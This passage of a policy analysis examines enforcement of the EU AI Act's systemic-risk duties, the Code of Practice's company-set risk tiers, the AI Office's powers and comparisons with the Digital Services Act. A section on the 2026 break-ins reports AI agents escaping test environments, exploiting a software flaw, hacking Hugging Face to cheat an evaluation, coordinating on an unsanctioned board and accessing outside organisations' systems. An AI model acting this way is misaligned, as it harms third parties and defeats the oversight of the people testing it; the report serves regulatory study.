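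Any fine would have to rest on the Act because, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out, the Code doesn't create legally binding obligations. The AI Office would need to find that Birch had failed to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks under Article 55(1)(b), using any departure from Measure 4.1 as evidence. On the procedural reading of Article 55, Birch would probably win unless its reasoning was careless. On the substantive reading, the AI Office could ask whether Birch should have used stronger safeguards, whatever its tiers required.

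The stricter company is therefore easier to catch. If Alder gave in to commercial pressure and released its model, it would breach its own Framework, while Birch could release an equally dangerous model without breaching its own. If Alder first raised its tier to match Birch's, its records would show that it made the change just after a model reached the old tier. A lawyer might well advise a new signatory to choose loose tiers from the start. The AI Office creates some pressure the other way, because it has access to every signatory's unredacted Framework and can ask the company with the loosest tiers to explain them.

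The Commission has begun to publish guidance on the chapter's open wording, but not yet on the tiers. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It considers the text's wording, context and purpose, proportionality, practical effect, and practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a detailed checklist for companies. A similar study of Measure 4.1 could make it much clearer what counts as an appropriate tier, and Birch would then find it harder to defend a figure that nobody else had endorsed.

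### Is this a deployment gate?

The chapter bars companies that sign it from releasing a model until they have decided that it meets their own criteria, which they write in advance and can revise. They must decide again whenever later evidence undermines their reasons. The chapter does not require prior approval, so a company that has decided to go ahead can release the model if the AI Office does not respond.

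A signatory of the Code voluntarily commits to checking its models against its own criteria. The nearest equivalent elsewhere in the Act is internal control for high-risk systems, where providers check against requirements that legislators wrote.

Commitment 8 adds some checks within the company. The Code presumes that an arrangement is sufficient if a board committee or other independent body oversees risk management and the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or product development. That separation should make it harder for a product team to release its own model without proper scrutiny. But the Code doesn't require the risk executive's consent for a release. Under Measure 1.1, companies describe "whether" input from governments and other outsiders influences their decisions, so a company could answer that it does not.

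### What the favourable assessments show

The chapter's supporters mostly compare it with companies' earlier practices. CSET wrote in July 2025 that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". It reported that hardly any developer had then defined an acceptable level of risk. It also cited a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Papadatos, who had given feedback on the drafts, called the Code "a massive step in the right direction". No company's framework then covered all four listed risks comprehensively. Anthropic's, for example, omitted manipulation, and Meta's omitted loss of control.

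The chairs and vice-chairs go further, calling their chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" in the statement on the Future of Life Institute's site. They are judging their own work, but they also list what it would need to succeed, including regular updates, a reporting channel for whistleblowers and many more technical staff at the AI Office. They drafted the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it, and warned that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

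These assessments are convincing as comparisons with earlier practice. A company that had never written down an acceptable level of risk now has to do so and defend it to a regulator. But the assessments are weaker evidence that the Code would stop a dangerous release, because the comparison is with a time when companies had almost no such obligations.

CSET and Papadatos also overstate the legal benefit of signing when they write that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", which Article 55 reserves for harmonised standards. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states in its objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". In the example above, the AI Office could therefore accept that Birch had followed every measure and still find a breach of Article 55.

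The two assessments disagree about the Code's openness to the public. Papadatos credits it with making companies publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, while CSET regrets that it offers so little transparency. The text supports CSET, because Measure 10.2 requires publication only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks and lets companies remove sensitive commercial information. Outsiders may therefore be unable to compare Alder's tiers with Birch's, which leaves the comparison mainly to the AI Office. An open letter of November 2026, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare.

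Papadatos also objects that the Code leaves out models that a company uses only for its own AI research, which he considers a crucial gap for loss-of-control risks. Measure 4.2 does cover development and use as well as release, but only for models that fall under the Act, so it would not cover a model that an American developer trains and uses only in the United States.

### Who has signed, and what binds the rest

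When the first signatures became public on 1 August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies had signed. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21. They include most of the leading Western developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are IBM, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo and Pleias. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to Article 55.

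An earlier version of the European Commission's list of signatories had 28 names besides xAI. Eight of those are no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta has joined. None of the eight is a leading model developer, so their absence doesn't change which of the most capable models the Code covers.

Meta is the most prominent company missing from the list. In July 2025 its head of international affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that Meta would not sign, as Mondaq reports. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also missing.

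Meta's absence matters more now. In October 2026 the company released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Constantin writes that Meta's obligations under the Act depend on whether it publishes the model's weights, but the Article 53 exemption for open models doesn't cover models with systemic risk. If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta says and Meta offers it in the EU, Article 55 should apply whether or not the weights are open.

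A company that hasn't signed the Code is still bound by Article 55, but it has not promised to define risk tiers or to withhold a model that fails them. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it should submit a report on how it intends to comply with the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the company should explain why its measures are sufficient, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's, so the Code is a benchmark even for companies that reject it. A non-signatory with no acceptance criteria would have to explain how it can mitigate systemic risks without deciding how much risk is too much.

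The Commission also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models. It says it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and it promised not to automatically treat them as having broken their commitments if they needed time to implement every measure. These are real incentives to sign, but they affect how closely the Commission scrutinises providers rather than what the law requires.

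Signatories may withdraw at any time. A company that found Measure 4.2 too burdensome could therefore leave the Code shortly before releasing a model that had failed the company's own criteria. It would then have to find another way to show the AI Office that it complied with Article 55, and the Office would already have a copy of those criteria.

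## Can the AI Office stop a model?

The AI Office can require a company to take a model off the EU market, and the Commission can fine the company if it refuses. But the Office needs grounds to act, and the model will usually be in use by the time it has them. Lawyers disagree about whether it can act earlier. The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

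### The powers in order

A case normally begins with technical compliance dialogues, which are informal and have no legal trigger. The European Commission expected to hold at least as many after August 2026 as before, and said the AI Office may use its formal powers where the talks "are not sufficient".

The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, may also issue an alert under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission can then request information, evaluate the model and request measures. It can also classify the model as one with systemic risk, which brings the model under Article 55.

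Article 91 lets the AI Office demand technical documentation, Model Reports and other compliance records from any provider of a general-purpose model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Office must need the information to check whether the provider complies, but it doesn't have to suspect a breach.

Under Article 92, the Office can test a model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets officials ask for the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change its state while it runs. They can also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and can make the company switch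 off any logging that would show what they are testing. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, after checking, among other things, whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months.

Article 93 lets the Commission request safeguards if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. So the Office must evaluate a model before it can insist on a safeguard such as a better filter. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 93 also lets the Commission tell a provider to comply with its lighter duties under Articles 53 and 54, but that provision doesn't mention Article 55.

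The heaviest measures are restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it from the market and recalling it. A restriction might limit the model to vetted customers. A withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also reaches people who already have the model. Article 93 sets no specific condition for these measures, only the general one that they be necessary and appropriate. A company facing withdrawal would surely argue that the Commission needs at least as much evidence for that as for requesting a safeguard.

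Before requesting a measure, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

The AI Office cannot yet act against some older models. Companies that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out.

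### How much a fine would hurt

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could therefore be fined up to 30% of it. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

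Christoph also gives a lower ceiling of 1% for companies that ignore a request for information or deny access to a model. That seems to be a mistake. Article 101 sets the same 3% ceiling for those failures as for a breach of the main duties, and the 1% figure comes from Article 99, which covers misleading information given to national authorities. A company therefore can't lower its maximum fine by refusing to answer.

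A maximum fine of three per cent of annual turnover equals about 11 days' revenue. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion could finish an important safeguard by delaying a release for six weeks, and expects the delay to cost it €400 million in profit. The maximum fine is €600 million, so waiting makes financial sense if the company thinks the chance of that fine is above two in three. If it expects a fine of half the maximum, releasing early is more profitable even if the fine is certain. The fine is a weaker deterrent for a fast-growing company because it is based on the preceding year's turnover. If that was only €10 billion, the maximum falls to €300 million, less than the cost of waiting.

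A company might fear having its model withdrawn from the EU market more than a fine, because withdrawal could cost it more. To use invented figures, if a fifth of the company's €20 billion annual revenue comes from the EU, and the new model brings in half of that, six months off the market would cost €1 billion in sales. Some customers would also switch to competitors permanently.

### The break-ins of 2026

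In July 2026, two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, broke out of a test environment that OpenAI had considered secure. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then hacked into Hugging Face's live systems to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

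*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's recent models similarly gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during testing. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test.

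OpenAI's models had already escaped from a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required about the escape. That is a serious weakness, because regulators learn of most problems from the companies themselves. OpenAI did notify the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

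### Does the Act reach a model before release?

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is released. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes two limits. Such work must still comply with other EU law, and the exemption doesn't cover testing "in real-world conditions", meaning temporary trials outside the laboratory. An escaped agent acts outside the laboratory, but nobody planned a trial there, so the second limit is hard to apply to the break-ins.

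Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks legislators never imagined agents escaping from a test, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting a product into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays his comments from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

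An anonymous Commission official answered him in the same report, saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a lab. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

The Commission had taken a broader position in September, when it told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. On that reading, the AI Office could question a company about an unsafe test environment before anything escaped from it, rather than having to wait for an escape that affected the EU, as the anonymous official's reading would require.

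Scannell has the better argument on the literal wording, because the exemption doesn't exclude tests that go wrong. The Commission's best support is Article 55, which covers risks that stem from a model's development. A duty to reduce those risks would achieve much less if it started only after development ended. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation built on concepts such as "placing on the market", which makes it hard to interpret how the Act applies to unreleased models.

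The AI Office can take some action without settling the question. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in the EU and have signed the Code of Practice, so the Office can ask how they secure their models and how they report incidents. If a model involved in a break-in was already on sale in the EU, the exemption wouldn't protect the company, since it covers only work before release. But a fine for the escape of an unreleased model would probably end up in court.

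One provision, Article 5(3) of the European Commission's implementing regulation, allows urgent interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission can use them only if it sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and has evidence that on its face shows a breach. It doesn't have to open formal proceedings first. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

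The Commission might be able to use this power to block a release, but only if the company has breached a duty, and a company can hardly breach duties that begin only with release. It could breach the duty to notify the Commission that it is developing one of the most advanced models, because that duty applies before release. For most other breaches, the Commission would have to rely on its interpretation that the duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle, including development.

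The other weakness is the regulation's legal basis. An implementing regulation can't add to the Act. This one rests on Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which cover how evaluations and fining proceedings are conducted, and its recitals don't mention interim measures. A company could ask the EU courts to annul an order on that ground. The Commission might reply that it was only doing urgently what Article 93 already allows. Even if the courts rejected the provision's use before release, it would still be useful against models already on the market, because "making available" covers any supply in the EU, not just the first.

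Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That is true only on the Commission's broader reading, if at all. No company has to submit a model for evaluation and wait for the result. The AI Office would also have to know that a worrying release was coming, but the Model Report may not arrive until release day or later.

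### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and says the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Some reports give a later date because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview that Euractiv published on 26 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

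Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people, or AI, from stealing their models. It also asked how much access the companies give external evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. She didn't name the recipients, and said some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not answering.

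The Commission's public tone hardened on 11 September, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that providers should get "their house in order" and that the Commission could even recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, how well developers can monitor their models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Constantin reports that Virkkunen told the panel the August questions also covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of. She also urged companies to release their newest models only after successful safety tests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). A regulator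 whose approval was required before release could have made such tests a condition.

Euronews reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies for more. According to Uuk's summary of the reporting, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

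By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission had publicly used only its power to request information and had not announced an evaluation, a required safeguard or a fine.

That isn't unusually slow for the Commission. Christoph recalls that the duties of very large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but its early cases produced no fines in the first year. An AI company can release several new models in that time, so a careful investigation may end with a finding about a model that few people still use.

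### How many people do the work?

Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In July, Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people, and a Commission official put the AI safety team at 38. The three figures are probably for the same unit, though Stan's could be for a smaller group.

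The chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, who led its drafting, had asked for 100 people in the AI safety unit. Virkkunen's figure is the safest to compare because it uses the same name for the unit, and it is a little over 40% of that number. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030, but for all supervision of general-purpose models, which is a broader task.

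Epoch AI counted about 20 models above the compute threshold in May 2025, so the unit would have roughly two people per model if it did nothing else. There are almost certainly more models now. The unit can call on outside experts, but Christoph warns that few evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office new work on high-risk systems.

A team of this size can read Model Reports and pursue a few serious cases, but it probably couldn't thoroughly evaluate every major release itself. The choice of cases is therefore very important, and a company with a weak but tidy report may well escape close attention.

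### Does the threat of withdrawal work like a gate?

The threat of withdrawal could influence a release even if the AI Office never makes a decision. A company that expects officials to examine its new model, and knows they could take it off the market, has good reason to settle their doubts before release. Otherwise it risks losing sales and letting down every business that has built a product on the model. Companies with safe models wouldn't have to wait for a permit. If the threat is credible enough, an official who raises a concern during a compliance dialogue might delay a launch almost as effectively as a formal refusal would.

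Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Soares that the legal powers already exist. He thinks the AI Office lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. The November 2026 open letter to the European Council similarly urged it to ensure full enforcement, with the Commission's requests for information followed by evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

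Companies have some reason to doubt the threat. The Commission has never withdrawn a model, and more than four months after the Hugging Face break-in it was still studying the answers to its questions. It would also face a political fight, since most of the leading developers are American and the Trump administration has criticised the EU's digital rules. But Soares reported in July that the Commission had announced an €890 million fine against Google under another of those rules, so American pressure doesn't always stop the Commission.

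Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools but thinks a provider could easily get around it by saying that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. He wants regulators to specify what they could require to prevent the next incident, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has solved the safety problem. Cutting off internet access would help more with escapes during testing than withdrawal from the market, which doesn't affect a model that the company hasn't released.

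Withdrawal works best for a model that runs only on computers belonging to the provider or its cloud partners, because the provider can switch off access for the whole EU within hours. This doesn't undo earlier harm, but the model can't cause much more in the EU unless someone has stolen the weights or EU users reach it through another country.

Stopping a model is much harder when people can download it. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights on a Monday and the AI Office discovers on Friday that the model gives dangerous help with pathogens. The company can delete the files from its page, but thousands of people may already have copies, and some will have posted them elsewhere. Neither the company nor the AI Office can switch off those copies, so a recall would be little more than a request that their owners delete them. The owners can also remove the model's safeguards.

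For downloadable models, therefore, the threat of enforcement is useful only if it deters the developer before release. It may well deter a large company with many European customers. A developer with little business in the EU has much less to lose, and the Commission might struggle to collect even the €15 million fine. An interim order before publication could prevent the damage if the developer obeyed it, but this power has the least certain legal basis, and the Commission would have to learn of the danger in time.

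## Why do critics call the regime self-assessment, and are they right?

The critics are right that the company that wants to release a model also makes the most important decision, which is how much risk is acceptable. They overstate their case if they mean nobody else sees the evidence, because outside testers and the AI Office both see some of it. Whether the duty makes models safer or only produces documents depends largely on how hard officials press companies about what they submit. There is some early evidence on this from the Digital Services Act, which puts much the same duty on large online platforms.

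The argument, put together from several critics, runs like this:

1. The provider chooses the tests, runs them, sets the level of acceptable risk and writes the report.
2. The provider profits from releasing the model.
3. The regulator sees the results too late, or lacks the means to check them.
4. Article 55 therefore produces more paperwork than safety.

Critics mostly use words other than "self-assessment" for Article 55. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* uses "self-assess" for companies that classify their own systems as not high-risk. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain come closer to calling Article 55 self-assessment in their open letter of November 2026. According to Uuk, they argue that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites the scholar Ebers for the view that providers largely certify themselves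 without independent technical scrutiny. That describes the Act's high-risk rules better than Article 55, which requires no certificate.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

The bluntest criticism comes from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in consultations on the Code of Practice. In its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), Muller and Teilhard de Chardin object that risk tiers and acceptance criteria lie "in the hands of the GPAI provider, which we find unacceptable". They argue that commercial actors shouldn't decide which systemic risks are acceptable, because those risks threaten democracy and public safety. Supporters of the Code describe the arrangement similarly. In Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Gustavo Gil Gasiola calls the Code promising but notes that providers judge risks by "their own pre-determined acceptance criteria".

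Providers have less control over the testing. The Code names four risks that every signatory must examine and normally requires external evaluators. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the search for risks can't be "a purely abstract exercise", because signatories have to draw out what the model can do in practice. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* also welcomes the external evaluation, although the organisation criticises how the Code came about.

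ALLAI's position is that all systemic risks are "inherently unacceptable". Taken literally, this would keep every advanced model off the market, because the probability of harm is never zero. ALLAI also asks what reasons, other than commercial ones, could justify releasing a model that has been shown to be capable of helping with weapons or large cyberattacks. But a model's abilities alone don't determine how much risk it poses. A model that could help an attacker but almost always refuses is less dangerous than the same model without safeguards. ALLAI's fallback proposal is more practical. It would require a provider that calls a systemic risk acceptable to show what public benefit justifies it.

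Although ALLAI criticizes company-made criteria, it was glad that the final Code dropped an official "unacceptable risk" threshold. Earlier drafts had recommended intervention only if a model was projected to reach that threshold and no effective mitigation existed, which ALLAI thought would let dangerous models go too far. Critics of company-made criteria can therefore also reject a common threshold if it is so high that it mainly gives companies permission to go up to it.

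Critics also object that companies influenced the Code. According to ALLAI, the last stage of drafting had few rounds of open feedback and several closed workshops with providers, and the result formalises the existing safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) cites "Coded for privileged access", a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) acknowledges the dispute but argues that the Code could still play "a vital role" in global governance. The Code's resemblance to company policies is by itself weak evidence that companies influenced the drafting, since the drafters had hardly any other practice to start from.

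The dispute over fundamental rights is better evidence. The third draft, of March 2025, let providers choose whether to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, called this reinterpretation of the Act "dangerous, undemocratic". The eight signatories had negotiated the Act for the Parliament and the Council and came from parties ranging from the Greens to the centre-right. Civil-society groups noted in CDT's *Joint Letter CSO CoP* (2025) that one of the draft's commitments covered only risks that providers had identified themselves.

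The protest largely worked. ALLAI credits the final text with no longer treating fundamental rights as secondary. But Hacker and colleagues find that the four risks every signatory must examine still hardly refer to fundamental rights, and do so only under harmful manipulation. So although a company must also look for other dangers, such as large-scale discrimination, it has much more freedom to conclude that it hasn't found any.

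### Does profit distort the judgment?

The worry about profit is older than Article 55. In November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to follow their own codes of conduct instead of binding rules, EISMD's *Letter to Mr Macron, Mrs Meloni, Mr Scholz* warned that companies regulating themselves "may prioritise their profits over public safety". The warning applies less directly to Article 55, which is binding and backed by fines, but companies still have the same incentive to put profit first.

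A company's interests mostly match the public's when it comes to everyday failures. A model that leaks business secrets or gives absurd answers loses customers, so the company has good reason to fix it. Their interests diverge for rare disasters that mainly hurt outsiders. Suppose a company worth €100 billion would earn an extra €5 billion by releasing a model now instead of after more safety work, and the early release adds a 1 in 100 chance of €2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is €20 billion, so society does better to wait unless other people gain at least €15 billion from the early release. But the company can't lose more than the €100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most €1 billion and it gains by releasing early.

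Critics of self-assessment are therefore most convincing about the risks that Article 55 exists to address. The company in this example might be honest and still set its acceptance criteria too loosely. However, makers of cars and medicines have a similar conflict of interest. This conflict is a good reason to have someone independent check the company's judgment, but it doesn't settle whether the check must come before release.

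### Does the regulator see enough?

Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao Ya, 2026). OpenAI also notified the EU under the Act, so his complaint is mainly about an authority that waits for companies to report incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, said on a Politico podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

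The Commission's own scientific and ethics advisers share part of this concern. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's statement of 16 November 2026, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, recommends that Europe expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. It calls for effective enforcement of the existing law rather than a new one, and for stronger testing for deployments that are high-risk or hard to reverse.

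The AI Office doesn't have to rely only on what companies tell it. It has opened a complaint tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a channel for firms that build on other companies' models. Mätzler reports that it has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Whistleblowers could be especially valuable, because an engineer may know that colleagues ignored a bad result that isn't in the Model Report.

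ALLAI goes too far in claiming that the Code requires no report on a specific model before deployment, since its own document correctly lists the Model Report among the Code's requirements. The real weakness is that the full report may arrive late.

Politicians can fix much of this without changing Article 55, by hiring more experts and backing them when they confront a large company. In *From Code to Compliance*, Soder and Prović (2025) take the view that the Code's success depends on political will and institutional capacity. However, hiring more experts wouldn't change who sets the acceptance criteria.

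### How safety planning turns into paperwork

Article 55 is an example of what Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in their 2003 article of that name, call management-based regulation, which requires firms to study their own risks and plan how to control them. They distinguish it from regulation that tells firms which equipment or technique to use and regulation that sets a result firms must achieve. American food safety rules, for example, require a processor to work out where contamination could enter its production line, choose controls for those points and keep records showing that the controls work.

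Coglianese and Lazer favour planning duties where firms differ too much for one technique to suit them all and where the government can't easily measure the result. Firms know their operations better than officials do, and can often find cheaper or more effective controls. The government can instead prescribe a technique where firms are alike, or set a limit where it can measure the result.

The difficulty of measuring AI risk is a strong reason for planning duties, while the variety among developers is a weaker one. *Bounding the Black Box* finds that no major framework has specified what acceptable risk means in measurable terms, or how anyone could verify compliance with such a threshold. A regulator also can't measure safety by waiting for AI catastrophes and counting them. But the developers of the most advanced models are few and use broadly similar methods, so prescribing particular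 safeguards, such as minimum security for model weights, is more feasible for them than for thousands of food processors. The drawback is that a prescribed technique could soon be out of date.

Management-based regulation can improve safety. Lori Bennear studied American state laws that required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals, and found in 2007 that factories under these laws cut their releases by more than other factories did.

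Such a regime can also decay into paperwork. A firm may write its first plan with care, then leave the annual update to compliance staff who change the dates and reuse the text. If inspectors lack the time or expertise to question the analysis, they may check only that every section is present. The firm then learns that a complete file is enough, and its engineers stop consulting the plan. Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair found something similar in a 2009 study of mining companies. Head offices had elaborate safety systems, but at some mines where workers distrusted management, people followed them as a ritual.

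An AI company's safety file could also become a ritual. The Code makes this harder by requiring raw test samples and external evaluators, which let officials check the company's written claims against other evidence. One sign of ritual would be a series of detailed Model Reports in which no bad result led to a delay, a restriction or a new safeguard. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) criticises the Act for specifying governance processes in too much detail. That detail could encourage ritual compliance if officials mainly check whether a company has carried out each process.

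### The same duty on large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest test of this kind of regime so far. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and to mitigate them. The Commission supervises the platforms directly, as it does AI providers. The duty first applied in 2023, two years before Article 55 took effect.

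Platforms face more outside scrutiny than AI providers. They must pay for an independent audit every year, publish their assessments and audit reports with confidential parts removed, and give approved researchers access to data. Platforms choose their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest, but outsiders can at least read the reports and dispute them.

Most of the first reports appeared in November 2024. Palumbo (2026), in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, finds them valuable as evidence of how platforms work, but considers it unclear whether they met the regulator's expectations. The reports list concrete measures, including limits on legal content that the platforms considered harmful. The duty has therefore produced more than paperwork, although a list of measures doesn't show that any risk went down.

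Marsh and Loi (2025), in *A Dual Track Approach to Systemic Risks ensures flexibility and transparency*, explain that metrics set by the Commission wouldn't easily solve this, because platforms and researchers might improve those numbers instead of the real outcome. They propose an open research process that collects and compares methods, alongside a separate compliance process with clearer standards. A platform could choose its own method but would have to defend it against the collected research, and outsiders could challenge its conclusions. Outsiders would find it difficult to challenge assessments of AI models, because they usually can't see the full assessment.

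The Commission's quickest success under the DSA came after TikTok failed to do a required risk assessment. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The DSA requires platforms to assess the risks of a feature likely to have a critical impact before launching it. The Commission opened proceedings over the missing assessment and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The Commission got the rewards withdrawn in under four months without a system of prior approval, but only after they had launched.

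The case was easy because the Commission could point to a missing document. Proving that a complete assessment is too optimistic is much harder. The first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaches of transparency rules, such as misleading "verified" badges, so it didn't settle whether the Commission can prove this either. The AI Office will probably also find it easier to punish a late or missing Model Report than a poor judgment about risk.

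The duty has survived a court challenge from Amazon, which argued that its marketplace shouldn't count as a very large online platform. In *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, Stanescu (2026) explains that the EU's General Court accepted that the duties interfere with the freedom to conduct a business and can be costly. The court upheld them anyway, because legislators have wide discretion in complex matters and a measure is unlawful only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". The ruling makes it harder for an AI company to argue that a duty to manage systemic risk is unlawful merely because it is expensive. But Amazon was disputing whether the duties applied to it, so the case gives little guidance on how good a risk assessment must be.

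Both laws now apply to ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated a very large online search engine under the DSA. OpenAI will therefore have to undergo a yearly audit of its risk assessment for ChatGPT as a search engine and publish that assessment, but it won't have to do either for its assessment of the more general model behind it. In an analysis summarised by Uuk, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface says she thinks the DSA should be the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, while the AI Act remains necessary for the underlying model. She recommends that the Commission's two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments.

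### Who may decide which risks society accepts?

Andrea Palumbo, a legal researcher at KU Leuven, objects on constitutional grounds. In Palumbo's view, even an honest and competent company shouldn't make some of these decisions, because they are political and EU law reserves them for the legislature.

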